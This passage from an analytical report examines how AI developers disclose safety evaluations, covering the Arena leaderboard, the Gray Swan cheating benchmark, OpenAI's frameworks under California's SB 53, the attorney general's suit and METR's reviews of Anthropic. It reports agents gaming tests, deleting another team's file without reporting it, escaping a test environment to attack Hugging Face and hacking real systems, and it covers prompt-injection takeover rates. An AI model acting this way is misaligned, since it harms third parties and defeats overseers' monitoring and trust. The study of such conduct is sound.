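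Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer can train a model to do well on the Arena. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, of which Arena contests made up none, 30% or 70%. On a set of 500 questions from the Arena, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on a general knowledge test, so the Arena data had not made them better overall. An AI model judged the Arena answers, which makes the result less certain than one based on human votes. But it suggests that private testing has a second benefit, because a company with more versions on the site receives more of the visitors' questions to train on. With three versions, Cohere received more than three times the share of questions it had received with one.

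Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclosed this, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than rival models. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the count of 27, which depends on correctly identifying unnamed models. But the site's operators have confirmed the practice itself, saying they helped Meta test Llama 4 before release "like we have helped many other model providers".

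The operators responded more fully in Arena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said their policy had included rules on testing before release since March 2024. They planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark which models they had retired. According to Arena, the bias from selecting the best version "vanishes rapidly". This is plausible for the part that comes from luck. If a version gets a lucky score from 2,000 votes and the site then adds 2,000 new ones, the lucky part shrinks by about half. However, new votes don't correct for a model trained to please the site's visitors, and a high rank may attract most of its publicity in the first few days.

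Giving every developer the same right to test privately would make the contest fairer, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions each developer had tried. Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena permanently publish the score of every version tested and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would work like a trial registry that also requires results.

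On the three-part test, Meta's case has outside evidence of how many versions the company tested, which most AI cases lack. But Singh and colleagues never saw the private versions' scores, so they couldn't check whether Meta published the highest one. The Arena's operators have those scores and could settle the question by publishing them. Product development could easily explain why a company tests 27 versions, but it is a poorer explanation for entering a version that differs from the one users get.

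### When several organisations test the same model

Inflated scores would be easy to spot if outsiders often repeated developers' tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do, using a database that combines public results from 30 organisations. The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark combinations in the database, the results came from only one party, so the database has no other party's score to compare them with. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and 12.5% on general benchmarks, but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance because the database covers public benchmarks, and many of the safety tests in system cards are developers' own.

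Where several organisations had scored a model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). These groups are a small part of the database. Counted another way, 7.2% of the roughly 900 combinations with more than one party showed a disagreement of that size.

Some of these disagreements may not be real. The threshold does not account for chance, and two more correct answers on a 30-question test raise a score by 6.7 percentage points. The database also has to match different names for the same model or benchmark. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, it was right for 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. In one of the study's examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on a knowledge test in one source and 61.8% in another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two sources may have tested different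 models.

Reuel and colleagues do not show whether the disagreements favour developers. Both of their detailed examples are disagreements between outside organisations. One is the Llama 3.2 example. In the other, the website LLM Stats gave GPT-5 a score of 84.7% on a set of maths problems, while the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 98.9%. A 14-point gap can therefore arise without any developer trying to make its model look good. The database contains 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark. Comparing those scores would show whether developers' figures are usually higher, although better set-ups could explain some of the difference.

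The study's evidence of poor record-keeping is much clearer. To repeat a test, an outsider needs at least the temperature and the maximum answer length and, for agents, a description of the test's plan and limits. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the scores. In the 180 cases with entries from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them on average.

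Carelessness by everyone explains the 0% better than concealment by developers does. People who copy a score from a developer's announcement into a database may not copy the settings too, so some of the missing details may be in the original documents. Outsiders, who have no product to protect, also left out most of the settings. For GPT-5, 202 of the 213 results lacked at least one of the two basic settings, and at most 27 of those 202 came from OpenAI.

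Poor records can still hide a developer's selective reporting of scores, as widespread late reporting does in drug trials. Registering a test plan in advance would make such selection visible, but none of the 635 benchmarks in the database had a link to a registered plan.

### Subjects that developers stopped covering

A developer can also leave a whole subject out of its reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published at a model's release with 183 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 152 came entirely from outsiders and 13 entirely from developers. In the other 18, developers tested rivals' models alongside their own.

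The study covered seven subjects: bias, harmful or sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reports on these subjects were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

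The decline in environmental reporting does more harm to the public record than the decline in bias reporting. Anyone with access to a model can ask it thousands of questions and look for stereotypes in the answers, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used. The emissions totals that Microsoft and Google publish cover the whole company and do not show how much is due to any one model. Likewise, only the developer knows where the training data came from and what it paid its moderators.

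Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who develop models, at both companies and non-profits, and found that developers often gave these disclosures low priority unless disclosure helped win customers or the law required it. This suggests neglect more than concealment, and a developer that never measured a model's energy use has no figure to withhold. But developers have a reason to prefer that explanation, since admitting to other priorities looks better than admitting to withholding a bad result. The priorities themselves also favour the developer if it measures only what helps sales.

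The decline may partly reflect new companies that never reported on bias, much as newcomers lowered the average score in the Transparency Index. For subjects that only developers can measure, outside sources can't supply the missing results, so the comparison can't show whether those results were bad.

### Outside tests of cheating by AI agents

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on new models and says it publishes every result, so a developer can't keep a bad score out of the tracker.

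*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table gives results for some of the 20 models.

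| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 4% and 63% is much too large to be due to chance.

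The ranking changes on another Gray Swan test, which measures whether attackers can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with a 2.3% and a 2.5% chance of being taken over within 15 attacks, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If each developer could publish only the test it preferred, Google would have good reason to choose this one and OpenAI the cheating test, and both would appear to lead on safety.

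Developers' own figures on cheating are hard to compare with Gray Swan's. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which means developers cannot run the same test. Developers may also define cheating differently. One that counts only attempts to tamper with the scoring would not count the agent that deleted another team's file. A developer could therefore accurately report a rate of 1% for a model while an outsider accurately reports 15%.

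According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model passed nearly all the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but did not check how many passes involved cheating. Kouremetis works at Dreadnode, one of the companies that had tested Gemini 2.5 for Google. He audited 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in a much larger share of the passes than earlier audits had. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't end it, so a model's cheating rate also depends on the instructions a tester chooses.

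*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore likely passed some Cybench tasks by cheating, though these studies don't establish how many.

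It is less clear that leaving out the check benefited Anthropic. A near-perfect score makes the model look more capable, which may attract customers. But in a safety report, a high hacking score suggests danger, so passes gained by cheating would make the model look more dangerous than it is. So whether an omission favours the developer can depend on the reader. There is also no sign that Anthropic had done the check and withheld the result.

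Like the outside tests of GPT-4.1, Gray Swan's figures don't show what a developer knew before release. The evidence of strategic disclosure would be much stronger if a developer's internal tests were later revealed to show a similar cheating rate that the developer had left out of its system card.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it sells private evaluations to the kind of companies it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its coverage is uneven too. In early December, it had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. But the tracker lists all its benchmarks, so readers can see which results a given model is missing.

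## OpenAI's two safety frameworks and California's disclosure law

A safety framework describes what a company will do with future models, so readers can check it only after the company releases a model and reports on it. Until 2026, a developer whose reports didn't match its framework risked little more than criticism. A California law now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the first public disputes over the law have concerned OpenAI.

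METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such frameworks, calling them "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Google published its own in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul commitments.

### Nine companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts in AI research and governance assigned the grades, including a separate grade for safety frameworks.

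| Company | Grade for safety framework | A weakness that the Index identified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | Thresholds are descriptions, not numbers |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unclear who can stop a release without the executives' agreement |
| Meta | C− | No mechanism for auditing the framework |
| xAI | D | Crossing a threshold has no set effect on release |
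| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D− | No published framework |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F | No full published framework |

The frameworks don't cover the same dangers. Google DeepMind has added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models to its framework. Meta's framework has provisions on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also tracked persuasion until OpenAI removed that category in 2025.

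Even where two frameworks cover the same danger, their thresholds can be hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's applies if the model helps "significantly", and OpenAI's applies if the help is "meaningful" compared with what the same people could do with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date makes OpenAI's threshold a little more definite, but each company decides whether its own model has met it.

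The Index recommends measurable thresholds for all four leading companies. Outsiders could check these more easily, though a score on a biology test may be a poor indicator of whether someone could build a weapon.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its opinions affect parts of the Index. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. That indicator is in a different category, so it doesn't affect the grades in the table.

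The Index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify.

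A reasonable argument for this position is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Anthropic also made the change in public, so it wasn't selective disclosure. But the change shows that readers can learn little from a threshold about what a company will do, because the company may change its promise before a model reaches the threshold.

### Rules that the company writes for itself

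California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report before or at the release of each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
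- publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The report can be part of a system card.

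These rules would have prevented some of the problems of 2025. Google published its risk results for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, and a developer can't do that with a model the law covers. But a developer could still release a model like GPT-4.1 without a report if it used less computing power to train the model than the law specifies. Outsiders often can't check this because developers keep the amount of computing power secret.

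The law permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The full text could matter a great deal to an investigator, who would otherwise have no record of what the company withheld.

The law has much less effect on what companies choose to measure. A company's framework must explain its thresholds for catastrophic risk, which "may include" several tiers, but the company sets those thresholds and decides how to test for them. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told *Fortune*.

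This gives companies a reason to write vague rules. A company that promises a particular test breaks the law if it skips that test, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Companies that endorsed the TCFD's climate recommendations similarly wrote more about climate without necessarily becoming more specific.

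Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers, so the publicity may harm a large developer more than the fine.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

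OpenAI disagreed, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the framework required these safeguards only when a high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

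OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because safeguards against a model acting on its own matter more if it can do so for long. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. (Encode's president was one of the seven experts behind the AI Safety Index.)

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, outsiders couldn't easily check whether it had complied. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

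OpenAI also clarified its rule too late, in the same report it used to show that it had followed the rule. This gave it the kind of freedom a drug researcher would have if they could register a vague outcome for a trial and settle its meaning in the article announcing the results. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by clarifying the framework before it released the model.

None of this shows that OpenAI concealed a bad result. It disclosed the High rating that started the dispute, and it published its interpretation where critics could find it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

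### Risk tiers missing from three reports

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it has declared as its framework under SB 53. The company also kept the Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. In its announcement, OpenAI described the new document as applying "relevant parts" of its approach to specific regulatory obligations.

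Having two frameworks makes the legal position less clear. The safeguards at issue in February came from the Preparedness Framework. If SB 53 binds OpenAI only to the framework it has declared, breaking a promise in the other one may no longer break the law. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices.

The new framework covers four kinds of risk and defines three tiers for three of them. The table shows the highest tier and the closest category in the 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework.

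| Risk | What a Tier 3 model can do | Closest Preparedness category |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use connected equipment to produce a biological threat without human help | Biological and chemical |
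| Loss of control | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and hide its actions so well that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control | AI self-improvement only |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined | None |

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards assigned a tier in any category. The cards instead gave results under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year, and stressed the lack of a loss-of-control assessment.

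OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched the rules. That doesn't explain why the company defined tiers and then left them out of its reports.

The allegation is plausible, but the framework's wording is weaker than Forlini's description of it. Forlini describes the framework as committing OpenAI to assign every new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI promises only to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", defines no tiers for manipulation, and calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement. The framework also contains no explicit promise to publish a tier for each model.

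Other passages support the Midas Project. OpenAI says it tests before release whether a model may have reached a new tier, and reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also says it documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it equates with the public report required by SB 53. Together, these passages suggest that OpenAI should have formed some view about tiers and published at least a summary. Either it formed no view, and may have broken its own procedure, or it reached a result that readers never saw.

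A court could find that OpenAI violated the law without finding that it chose the older format to hide a weakness, because the duty to follow a framework doesn't depend on a company's motive for ignoring it.

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. This is the framework's highest level, reserved for models that can carry out advanced cyberattacks on their own. The rating is the best evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to make Astra look harmless, because a company with that aim would not publish it. The 2025 definition of Critical is also almost word for word the definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence, so a reader who compares the two frameworks can work out roughly what the missing cyber tier would have been.

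That comparison doesn't work for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework's self-improvement category covers part of the subject, but a model can evade its developer's monitoring without being able to improve itself. A high cyber rating may also impress customers who want a capable model, but few would pay more for a model that is hard to control. The published rating therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI would have been equally open about loss of control.

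In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that in realistic browsing and workplace tests the model was significantly less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two models, but it doesn't establish how dangerous GPT-6 Astra is, which is the purpose of a tier.

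The omission probably wasn't a response to OpenAI's July disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet, because the GPT-5.6 preview already lacked tiers in June. The tiers were also missing in every category, including those where readers could infer them from the older ratings. The people preparing system cards may simply have kept using a familiar template after the company wrote a new framework for regulators. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework, which makes such a mismatch more plausible.

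The case fails the first step of the three-part test because no outside record shows which loss-of-control tier OpenAI assigned or would have assigned. But the mismatch between the documents is real. OpenAI had described its measures in advance, so critics were able to find the mismatch without access to the company.

### The attorney general's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The case arose from the July escape, in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

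The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. The company had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew the environment was flawed, removed safeguards while training and testing models, and broke its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped.

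The suit was brought under other California laws, not SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger the community. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the claims under those laws, including false or misleading statements about safety, the agents' use of stolen or falsified credentials, and the development of highly capable models without matching safeguards, but it does not list the missing risk tiers.

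The older laws may suit the case better. The attorney general wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the dangerous activity as well as pay penalties, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. Most of the allegations also concern experiments inside the company, and OpenAI says its SB 53 framework covers models it has released and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. The choice of older laws therefore doesn't mean that the attorney general has rejected the Midas Project's argument.

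OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Other developers' models have escaped tests too, but that doesn't address the claim that OpenAI's statements were misleading. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

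According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI's model reports did not include this figure. It is hard to know how alarming it is, because the complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control, date the incidents or separate serious ones from trivial ones. If many took place before June, OpenAI would have had a stronger motive to leave a loss-of-control tier out of its reports on GPT-5.6.

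The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been with investigators. The attorney general served a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Companies often contest the scope of a subpoena, so this response alone doesn't show that the missing material is damaging.

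If the case continues, the court could order OpenAI to hand over its internal records. Those might show what the company knew when it made its public assurances, evidence that almost every AI case so far has lacked. If they instead show that it overlooked the warning signs, its assurances would have been wrong, but it would not have withheld anything it knew.

### Trusting companies and checking them

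SB 53 follows an approach that the 2025 California report on AI policy called "trust but verify". Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be out of date, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public unprotected. SB 53 is partly a way to gather that evidence.

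Ziosi and her co-authors think the law is a good first step but not enough. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They leave open the question of how detailed frameworks should be, and companies currently have the most freedom on this point. One of the authors has since joined Anthropic and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, though neither move shows that the report favours developers.

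The OpenAI disputes suggest that checking compliance is the weaker half of the design. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards, but it couldn't tell whether the company's judgement about autonomy was right or whether a tier existed in an internal document. Incident reports may not fill this gap. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control to the state if it causes death or injury. A separate rule covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many escapes from a test environment could fall outside both rules.

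According to Ziosi, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law more in timing and supervision than in the kind of document it requires. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish an annual report, which would give readers at least one account in a format the developers don't choose.

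## Outside review and standard templates for AI safety reports

Until government offices like New York's publish their own assessments, readers depend mostly on outside reviewers invited by the developers. The most informative example so far is METR's review of the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. METR read a fuller version than the one released to the public and told readers where the difference mattered.

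### What METR read and the public did not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the dangers of misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic used eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment was low. One is that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, skill at acting unnoticed). Others are that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably stop many kinds of catastrophic harm.

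Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave less weight to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They may not reach the same conclusion about the next model, because it will be more capable and Anthropic will have to rely more on the arguments they found weak.

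The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models, one of the company's main precautions, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Few AI cases meet as much of the three-part test as this one. METR's reading of the internal version provides an independent record, and the omission made Anthropic's precautions look better than they were. But Anthropic has a plausible security reason for withholding examples of what its monitoring missed. Outsiders who haven't seen the examples can't judge whether Anthropic could have published them in general terms.

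Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could see what Anthropic had removed from the public version but not what it had never written down. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, none of which altered a conclusion.

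Reviewers can catch ordinary mistakes too. In May, METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. This looks like a slip, but an outside reader would have had little chance of finding it. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, because it was small and its questions were too coarse. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

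### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

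The public sentence gave Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt. The doubt mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

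This comes closer to passing the three-part test than any other AI case so far. METR read both the private and public versions, and the public one made it sound more certain that the speed-up was below two. Secrecy is a fairly weak explanation for the difference, since a competitor would learn little from "we may be above two". A better explanation is that Anthropic believed its estimate was too high and stated that belief too firmly. It also gave the private version to an evaluator that was going to publish a review, which would be odd if it wanted to keep the contents secret.

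METR made its own estimate of a related quantity, the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

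METR published the whole range, which showed readers how much the answer depended on the method. A company could have published only the 1.1 to sound cautious about its progress, or only the 2.9 to impress investors.

Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than no disclosure, but they have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence shows.

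The reviews were also slow. METR did not publish its verdict on the models of 15 July until 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then, Anthropic could already have been using newer ones.

### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, announced that a METR team was starting to work with access like an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers, who get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.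 For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

Preparing material for an outside reviewer can lead a developer to find incidents it had missed. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff gathering material for METR in August noticed a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The July disclosure was incomplete because of a gap in the search, which Anthropic might not have discovered without METR's request.

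The commentator Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that also hosts some of them. It accepts no cash from AI companies but does accept free use of the models they sell. Gyges adds that a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic provided some of METR's recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

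Despite these ties, METR's reviews read as independent. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in two reviews and thought the company might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had reported not crossing. A reviewer can still go easy on friends in ways that the published review doesn't show, such as by not asking for a particular file. METR also has an intellectual stake, since it was the first to propose the kind of safety frameworks it now helps to assess.

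Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Anthropic has also hired a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic itself pays Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). A firm that hopes for years of further work from a client has a stronger reason to please that client than a non-profit that takes no fee does.

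Outside review helps most with the problem of developers choosing their own measures, because a reviewer can recalculate a figure or add one that the developer left out. Embedded reviewers can also examine models the company uses only internally, which most published documents don't cover. But the developer still decides when to publish its own report and what it contains. Outside reviewers also need the developer's invitation, so a developer with more to hide can choose not to invite them.

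### STREAM

Each reviewer also chooses its own format, so two reviews can be as hard to compare as two system cards. A template fixes the fields in advance, so everyone can see when a developer has left one blank, although the developer can still fill in a field badly.

STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Suppose the only such result in a model card is a score of 62% on a virology test. The table shows what the six parts of STREAM would add.

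| Part of STREAM | What the developer reports | What a reader learns about the 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability tested, the danger it relates to and the score that would cause concern | Whether 62% is a worrying score |
| Test construction | The number and type of questions, and the marking method | How precise the score is (with 100 questions, give or take about 10 points) |
| Elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards in place and the effort to get the best performance | Whether the model didn't know the other answers or refused to give them |
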